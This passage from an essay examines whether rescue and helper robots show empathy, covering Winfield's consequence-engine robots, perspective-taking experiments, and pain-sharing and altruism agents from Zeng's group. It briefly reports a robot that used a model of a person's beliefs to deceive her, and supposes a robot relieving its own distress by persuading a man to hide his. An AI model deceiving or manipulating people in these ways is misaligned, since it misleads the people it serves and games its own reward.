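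This suggests running a fast system and a slow one side by side. The e-puck did this in a simple way, running infrared obstacle avoidance alongside its slower engine. Wu and colleagues describe a modern equivalent from other research, in which a fast detector flags anything unusual and a slower language model then assesses whether it matters. They point out that such a detector responds only once something has started to go wrong. In a robot near people, the slow system could decide whether to help, and the fast one could stop or slow the arm whenever someone came within reach, although stopping would not help a woman who stumbles towards the stairs.

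The published tests also measure the wrong thing for this purpose. A trial with the cup counts as a success if the robot picks it up as instructed, whatever it might have done to someone standing nearby. The corridor experiment did at least record how long the robot spent too close to others. A test for a home robot would also need to compare what happened to people with and without the robot. It would have to count unwanted interruptions, frights and missed medicines as well as falls, and include people who change direction or refuse help. It would also need to record what the robot predicted, so researchers could tell whether a bad result came from a wrong forecast, a slow decision or a score that left out the harm.

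## Whether predicting harm to someone is empathy

Someone who steps in front of a woman walking towards a hole may have noticed that she hasn't seen it, imagined her fall and felt alarmed. The Bristol robots would also move into her path, but they represent far less about her. Whether their behaviour is a simple form of empathy depends partly on what they represent and partly on what makes them act on it.

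### What the robot represents about a person

The table lists what the published versions of the rescue robot represent about the person, who was always a second robot.

| What the robot represents | Where it comes from | Which version |
|---|---|---|
| Position, heading and speed | External cameras | All |
| Destination | Direction of gaze or travel | NAO |
| Whether or how closely she will approach the danger | Simulation | All |
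| What makes her stop or turn | A fixed assumption that she avoids whatever is in her way | All |
| Whether the robot is following her order | Speech recognition, and a fixed assumption that she wants to be obeyed | 2017 NAO |
| Whether she will take advice | A fixed assumption that she will | Shell game |
| Whether she knows about the danger | Her reply when the robot calls "danger!" | Some trials |

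Very little of this concerns her mind. The robot assumes that she wants her orders followed and, in the shell game, that she believes its advice. It treats her as unaware of the danger unless she says she knows about it.

The NAO robot could use more of the information in a person's gaze. If she looks straight at the dangerous table, the robot predicts only that she is heading for it, while a human onlooker might think she has seen the danger.

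The robots neither have nor model feelings, as Winfield concedes, so a terrified person and a calm one get the same score if they end up in the same place. Vanderelst and Winfield's design allows for a simulation of the person's emotions, and they suggested that a robot short of time could judge an action by the emotions it would cause, but they implemented neither idea.

Winfield still thinks the robots predict or infer beliefs, desires and intentions in a simple sense. He argues that a robot has a machine version of a belief when it classes the path on its left as safe, or classes another agent as heading for danger and therefore unaware of it. Calling the second a belief is generous, because the robot starts by assuming that everyone is unaware. It would class a repairer walking to the hole with her tools the same way until she answered its warning.

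### Predicting by rule or by imagining oneself

According to Winfield, a robot can model another agent either by applying a rule, such as the straight-line model, or by running its whole consequence engine again from the other agent's position and predicting that the agent will do what the robot would do there. The rescue robots use a rule to predict what the person will do, so they lack the perspective-taking that simulation theory describes.

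The robot's own simulation engine includes a map of the hole, which the robot uses to steer round it. If the robot ran the same engine from the woman's position, it would predict that she would steer round the hole too, and it would not rescue her. To predict her fall by simulation, it would have to remove the hole from the simulated woman's map but keep it in the simulated floor. It would then represent a difference between what is there and what she knows is there, which is close to what developmental psychologists mean by understanding another mind.

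The straight-line model avoids this difficulty because it attributes no knowledge to her, so its prediction is right when she hasn't seen the hole and wrong when she has.

In the pedestrian experiment, each robot predicted that the other would go straight on just as both turned. Winfield suggests that this demonstrates false beliefs. The robots' predictions were false, but psychologists usually test whether someone can recognise that another person's belief is false, and neither robot represented the other as believing anything. Winfield is sure that none of his robots would pass the tests that Premack and Woodruff gave to chimpanzees, and the results of those tests are disputed.

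### Robots that put themselves in another's place

Vanderelst and Winfield did use the second method in an experiment on imitation. One robot watched another of the same kind move to a goal, and then had to achieve the same goal. The observing robot considered goals that might explain what it had seen, simulated what it would have to do to reach each one, and compared the results with the other robot's path.

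| What the first robot did | What the second robot inferred | What the second robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to its goal | The end point is the goal | Went straight there |
| Took a detour although the direct way was open | The detour was part of the aim | Took the detour too |
| Took a detour because an obstacle blocked the way | Only the end point mattered | Went straight there |

A robot that copied movements would have taken both detours, and one that copied only the final position would have taken neither. To tell the detours apart, the robot had to work out whether it would have needed one in the other robot's place. Winfield plots three runs of each arrangement, which is enough to show that the method can work.

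This ability would be useful in a rescue. If a woman walks round a barrier to reach the hole, her detour suggests that she means to get there, whereas the straight-line model predicts only that she will fall. But the method works best when the two agents are alike. If she took a detour to avoid a dog that the robot couldn't detect, the robot would wrongly conclude that she wanted to go where the detour took her.

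Gray and Breazeal used a similar method with people. As Winfield describes their experiment, the robot simulated its possible actions and how a person would probably perceive them, reusing its own mechanisms for the person's side of the simulation. Gray and Breazeal justify this by pointing out that humans and robots both have bodies with which they sense and affect the same physical world. That makes it reasonable to use a robot's own machinery to estimate what a person can see from where she is standing, but it is a weaker reason to use that machinery to estimate what frightens her.

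Their robot represented a person's beliefs, which the rescue robots hardly do, but it used them to choose actions that would deceive her about what it was doing. It still fits the definition in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), which counts any agent with beliefs about another's mental state as capable of empathy. The paper notes that such an agent could use what it learns to cooperate or to compete. This definition covers cognitive empathy and does not require any motive to help.

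Winfield also proposes, as a thought experiment, that one robot could tell another about an action it had simulated, and the listener could run the action in its own internal model. A person might similarly ask a care robot, "What would you do if I fell down?" The robot would simulate the fall and describe its response. This would help her predict the robot, which may have a model of her while she has no model of it, or a mistaken one, but the robot would not learn what falling is like for her.

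### Whether a scoring rule can amount to concern

Perhaps a rescue robot does not need to feel anything for the person it rescues. A lifeguard who pulls a man out of the water while thinking about something else has still saved him, and a frightened lifeguard may do worse. On this view, the only empathy a robot needs to keep someone safe is an accurate prediction of harm and a rule that puts the person's safety first. Engineers can read and test the rule, and the robot will not panic.

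In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven written responses, about 8% of the total, favoured a robot that had no feelings of its own but understood people's. One respondent did not expect robots to feel pain but wanted them to understand it, "both physical and emotional". *Implementation of an Artificially Empathetic Robot Swarm* similarly argues that cognitive empathy has many uses in robots that work in groups, but that emotional empathy has no significant use yet because robots do not commonly have or show emotions.

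The rescue robots do not understand pain, but a robot could understand it without feeling any. Vanderelst and Winfield cite RIBA, a nursing robot that lifts patients out of bed and uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable they are. A rescue robot with a comparable model of fear could approach a nervous man more slowly when it had time.

It is harder to say whether a robot that follows a protective rule also has concern for the person it protects. In the shell game, the helpful robot and the harmful one made the same predictions and differed only in how they scored them, so any concern had to be in the scoring rule.

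The rule does resemble concern in one way. The ethical robot's total includes only the person's score, so it helps her without seeking a reward for itself. It hardly matters that programmers installed this preference, since parents do not choose to love their children either. The preference is easy to reverse, but that does not prove it was never concern. A brain injury can make a kind man callous, and few people would conclude that his earlier kindness was false.

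But the rule's score depends only on distance from a labelled point. Vanderelst and Winfield used the same curve and constants for a dangerous table and for a button that lost a game. If one table caught fire while a harmless one was labelled dangerous, the robot would keep the woman away from the harmless table and let her walk into the flames. Someone who cared about her would notice the fire without being told to measure her distance from it. They would also try something else if their first attempt to help failed, and stop if they were hurting her.

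The robot is therefore better described as having a protective preference than as being concerned for her. The difference is partly one of degree, because a robot that looked for new hazards, represented more kinds of harm and checked whether its help had worked would come closer to concern, even if it felt nothing.

### The case for robots with feelings

Other researchers think empathy has to begin with feeling. The roboticist Minoru Asada proposes to build it up in roughly the order in which it may develop in people, a programme that *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy* calls "affective developmental robotics". *Artificial consciousness* explains that his design gives a robot a simulated nervous system for pain and simulated mirror neurons, which are active both when an agent does something and when it sees another do it. The mirror neurons would let the robot feel another's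 pain, and Asada hypothesises that empathy and a basic morality would develop from this.

*Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) describes a similar order in the "Russian doll" model of empathy. The innermost layer is unconscious emotional contagion, as when one baby's crying sets off another's. Working out what others think is an outer layer that comes later. On this account, the Bristol robots have part of an outer layer but none of the inner ones.

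In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore and colleagues link empathy in robots to having a vulnerable body, reasoning that a robot with nothing to lose has no basis of its own for treating a person's injury as bad. In a related proposal, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suggest that machines that regulate their own internal condition could acquire motives and a way of evaluating their behaviour that resemble feelings. Gonier and Adduci make the broader claim in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) that moral decisions in general require empathy.

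A robot that shares people's emotions has a practical appeal, because a scoring rule covers only the harms that somebody listed. If the robot came to share a man's fear as it approached him, it would have a reason to slow down even if no designer had thought of fear.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested part of this idea in simulation. The agents learned by trial and error to keep their own internal condition within a healthy range (homeostasis). They learned to help a partner when the partner's condition directly affected their own, but not when they could merely observe it. They also learned to help when they had to infer the partner's condition from its outward expressions, as they got better at this.

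An invented example shows why. Suppose that giving away food worsens an agent's condition by 1 and improves its partner's by 5. An agent that only observes its partner loses 1 by sharing. If half of any change in the partner's condition also affects the agent, sharing pays:

change in the agent's condition = −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5

The experiment supports the view that information about another's need does not by itself produce help, but the agents' only motive was to look after themselves. A designer can avoid the problem by putting the person's safety directly into the robot's score, as the Bristol group did, so the result does not show that a helpful robot needs feelings.

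Coupling is no harder to reverse than a scoring rule. If the weight in the example were −0.5, the agent would benefit from its partner's losses. Taking food that improved its own condition by 1 and worsened its partner's by 5 would give it a total benefit of 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. A robot that shares feelings is safer than one with a scoring rule only if its designers, and anyone else who can edit its code, keep the weight positive.

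Simulated pain that a robot does not feel is just another number that affects its behaviour. But if the robot does feel it, the manufacturer would be producing machines that suffer whenever the people around them do. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050 because conscious machines might suffer.

### An agent that learns from its own pain

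Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing has built several agents of the kind that Asada's account recommends. An early one had only cognitive empathy, which the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) presents as a way to help other agents avoid danger. Feng, Zeng and Lu added a form of pain in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (2022).

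They took the idea for the task from an experiment in which rats learned to open a door and free a trapped companion. Their agents were pentagons moving on a simulated grid. The rescuer first learned about pain by itself:

1. The agent explores the grid and predicts where each move will take it.
2. It hits a dangerous object, which damages its steering, so a command to go right now takes it left. Its prediction fails, and the program registers pain.
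3. Pain makes the agent turn red. It then sees its own colour, and the links between seeing red and turning red grow stronger.
4. After 100 rounds of training, seeing another agent turn red activates the neurons that represent its own pain. Another group of neurons stays inactive when the colour belongs to someone else, so the agent does not turn red itself.

The network is small, with 40 simulated neurons for emotion, 50 for movement and 40 for perception. Pain depends on the difference between where the agent expected to be and where it is, added up over the pentagon's five corners:

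pain signal = sum of (predicted x − actual x)² + sum of (predicted y − actual y)²

Each grid square is 25 units wide. If the agent goes left instead of right, every corner is two squares from where it should be, and the squared distances add up to 5 × 50² = 12,500. Feng and colleagues then reduce every value above 3,125 to 3,125, because the program uses only whether the signal is above zero. Pain is therefore either present or absent, and the program does not distinguish a minor injury from a severe one.

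In the rescue task, the trained agent was in a safe zone with a switch, while its companion explored a danger zone with no way out. When the companion hit the dangerous object and turned red, the agent's pain neurons became active. The agent eventually touched the switch by accident and opened a passage. The companion escaped and recovered, and the shared pain stopped. The agent treated this relief as a reward and learned a quick route to the switch. Feng and colleagues illustrate the rescue and the neurons' activity but report no success rate.

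Feng and colleagues add a model of feeling. Their pain signal does some of what pain does in an animal, since it registers damage and gives the agent a reason to end it. The experiment provides no evidence that the agent feels anything, and the researchers call their pain model "just a prototype".

Unlike the Bristol robots, the agent has something of its own at stake, but it starts to help only after its companion is hurt. The e-puck acts when it predicts a fall. Feng and colleagues distinguish the failed predictions of movement in their model from the brain's ability to predict an injury. A rescue robot would need to predict injuries too, or it would reach the hole after the woman had fallen in.

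The agent learns to do whatever stops the shared pain, which in this task means opening the passage. In a home, a robot might stop its own distress just as well by turning its camera away or persuading a man to hide his. A designer would have to reward the robot for the man's recovery rather than for the disappearance of his signs of distress, so the robot would need another way to track his condition.

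In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) extended the model so that shared distress suppresses simulated dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, and the agent learns to restore it by helping. They tried this in a two-agent rescue, in interactions between robots and in a version of the snowdrift game, in which each player would prefer that the other clear the snow. When they varied the level of empathy, agents with more of it were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to relieve another's distress.

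Zhao and colleagues criticise external rules and rewards because they work only in the situations for which someone wrote them. Yet they add a rule of their own, a feedback function that treats altruism as a basic duty so that the agent puts it ahead of self-interest. The shared distress gives the agent a reason to help, but the designers still decide how much that reason counts against the agent's own task. Like the 2022 agent, this one combines a model of feeling with an explicit priority in the score.

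### Empathy as another term in the score

The group's later agent has no simulated pain. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases it on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent moves around a 7-by-5 grid. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can smash adjacent vats, some of which contain a trapped person.

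In a limited sense, the agent learns what it is like to be trapped. If it enters a vat during training, it cannot get out until the episode ends. It also has a set of imaginary tasks with randomly chosen rewards, and it uses its own experience to estimate how well it could do at each task from any position. An agent that can move around will usually find better rewards than one stuck in a vat, so the agent assigns a low value to being trapped.

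To judge an action, the agent applies these estimates to the other person's position. It compares how well it could do there after the action with how well it could do there if it did nothing, and averages the difference over all the imaginary tasks. This is the empathy term. A second term penalises actions that reduce the agent's own future options, such as breaking a vat. Leaving out a scaling factor, the total is:

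total = task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other person

The weights α and β set how much each consideration counts. Tong and colleagues removed the extra terms in turn and measured how often the agent rescued the person over the last 100 training episodes:

| Where the trapped person is | Task reward only | With damage penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the direct route to the goal | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
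| Off to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Where a rescue needs a longer detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The agent with no empathy term rescued the person 98.7% of the time when the vat was in its way, because smashing the vat was a shortcut. That layout alone would have made the agent look almost perfectly altruistic, but it showed no tendency to help when the person was moved off its route. Tests of robot empathy need comparisons like this, with a layout where helping and finishing the task require different actions.

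The damage penalty mattered most when nobody was trapped. With a single vat on the direct route, 99.2% of vats survived when the agent had both the penalty and the empathy term, compared with 0.7% with the empathy term alone. In the layout that needed a detour, however, slightly fewer vats survived with the penalty (52%) than without it (56%), although Tong and colleagues attribute the agent's care there to its goal of limiting damage. They suggest that leaving vats intact may also serve the other person's interests.

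Of all these agents, this one comes closest to simulation theory, because it uses its own experience to evaluate another's situation. But the evaluation involves no feeling and hardly even a model of one. The value it gives to the trapped person measures how much that person could still do. Using this measure would be a mistake with a toddler behind a stair gate. Opening the gate gives him more places to go, and the agent's estimates assume that he will make the best use of them, so the empathy term would reward the agent for letting him out.

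Tong and colleagues say that the agent's altruism arises from within, because the task gives no reward for a rescue. But they wrote the empathy term and chose its weight, β, and a negative value would penalise the same rescue. They acknowledge that the agent does not understand human morality and that their test world is too simple. The agent sees the whole grid, and the other person never moves.

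The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed building objectives such as empathy into systems that plan with world models. One such system, V-JEPA 2-AC, chose its movements by scoring how closely the predicted result matched a photograph. Adding empathy would mean adding a term to that score for the effect on people. The term would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the Bristol rule. It would also require a world model that predicts what happens to people, which V-JEPA 2-AC's model does not do.

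### Whether empathy would guide a robot well

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz would question the aim of giving robots empathy, because they consider empathy a poor moral guide even in people. Zhao and colleagues, who build empathetic agents, accept part of this criticism, noting that empathy can lead people to favour relatives or their own group, which interferes with fair decisions.

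A robot could acquire this bias from how it learns to recognise distress. Feng and colleagues' agent recognises pain in its companion because both turn red when hurt. A robot that learned to share distress in this way would respond most strongly to people who showed it in ways the robot recognised. It might go to a man shouting about a sprained wrist and pass another who lay unconscious. People who had facial paralysis, or who had learned not to complain, would get less help for the same injury. A robot that predicted the consequences for each person would not have this particular bias, although it could be biased in other ways if it predicted some people's movements more accurately than others'.

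This is a good reason not to let shared distress decide whom a robot helps, but empathy may have other uses. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that both feeling and reason matter to morality. It cites evidence that affective empathy contributes to moral development, and even to impartial regard for others. The essay recommends aiming for compassion, which it describes as recognising suffering, feeling connected to others in general and wanting to relieve their suffering.

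A robot could divide the work along those lines. It could use people's expressions of distress to learn which of its actions hurt or frighten them, including harms its designers had not listed. To choose between two people, it could use a separate rule that gave the same injury the same weight, however loudly each person complained. It would also need a way to detect injuries people do not show, such as a model of the body like RIBA's, so that it did not leave the unconscious man on the floor.
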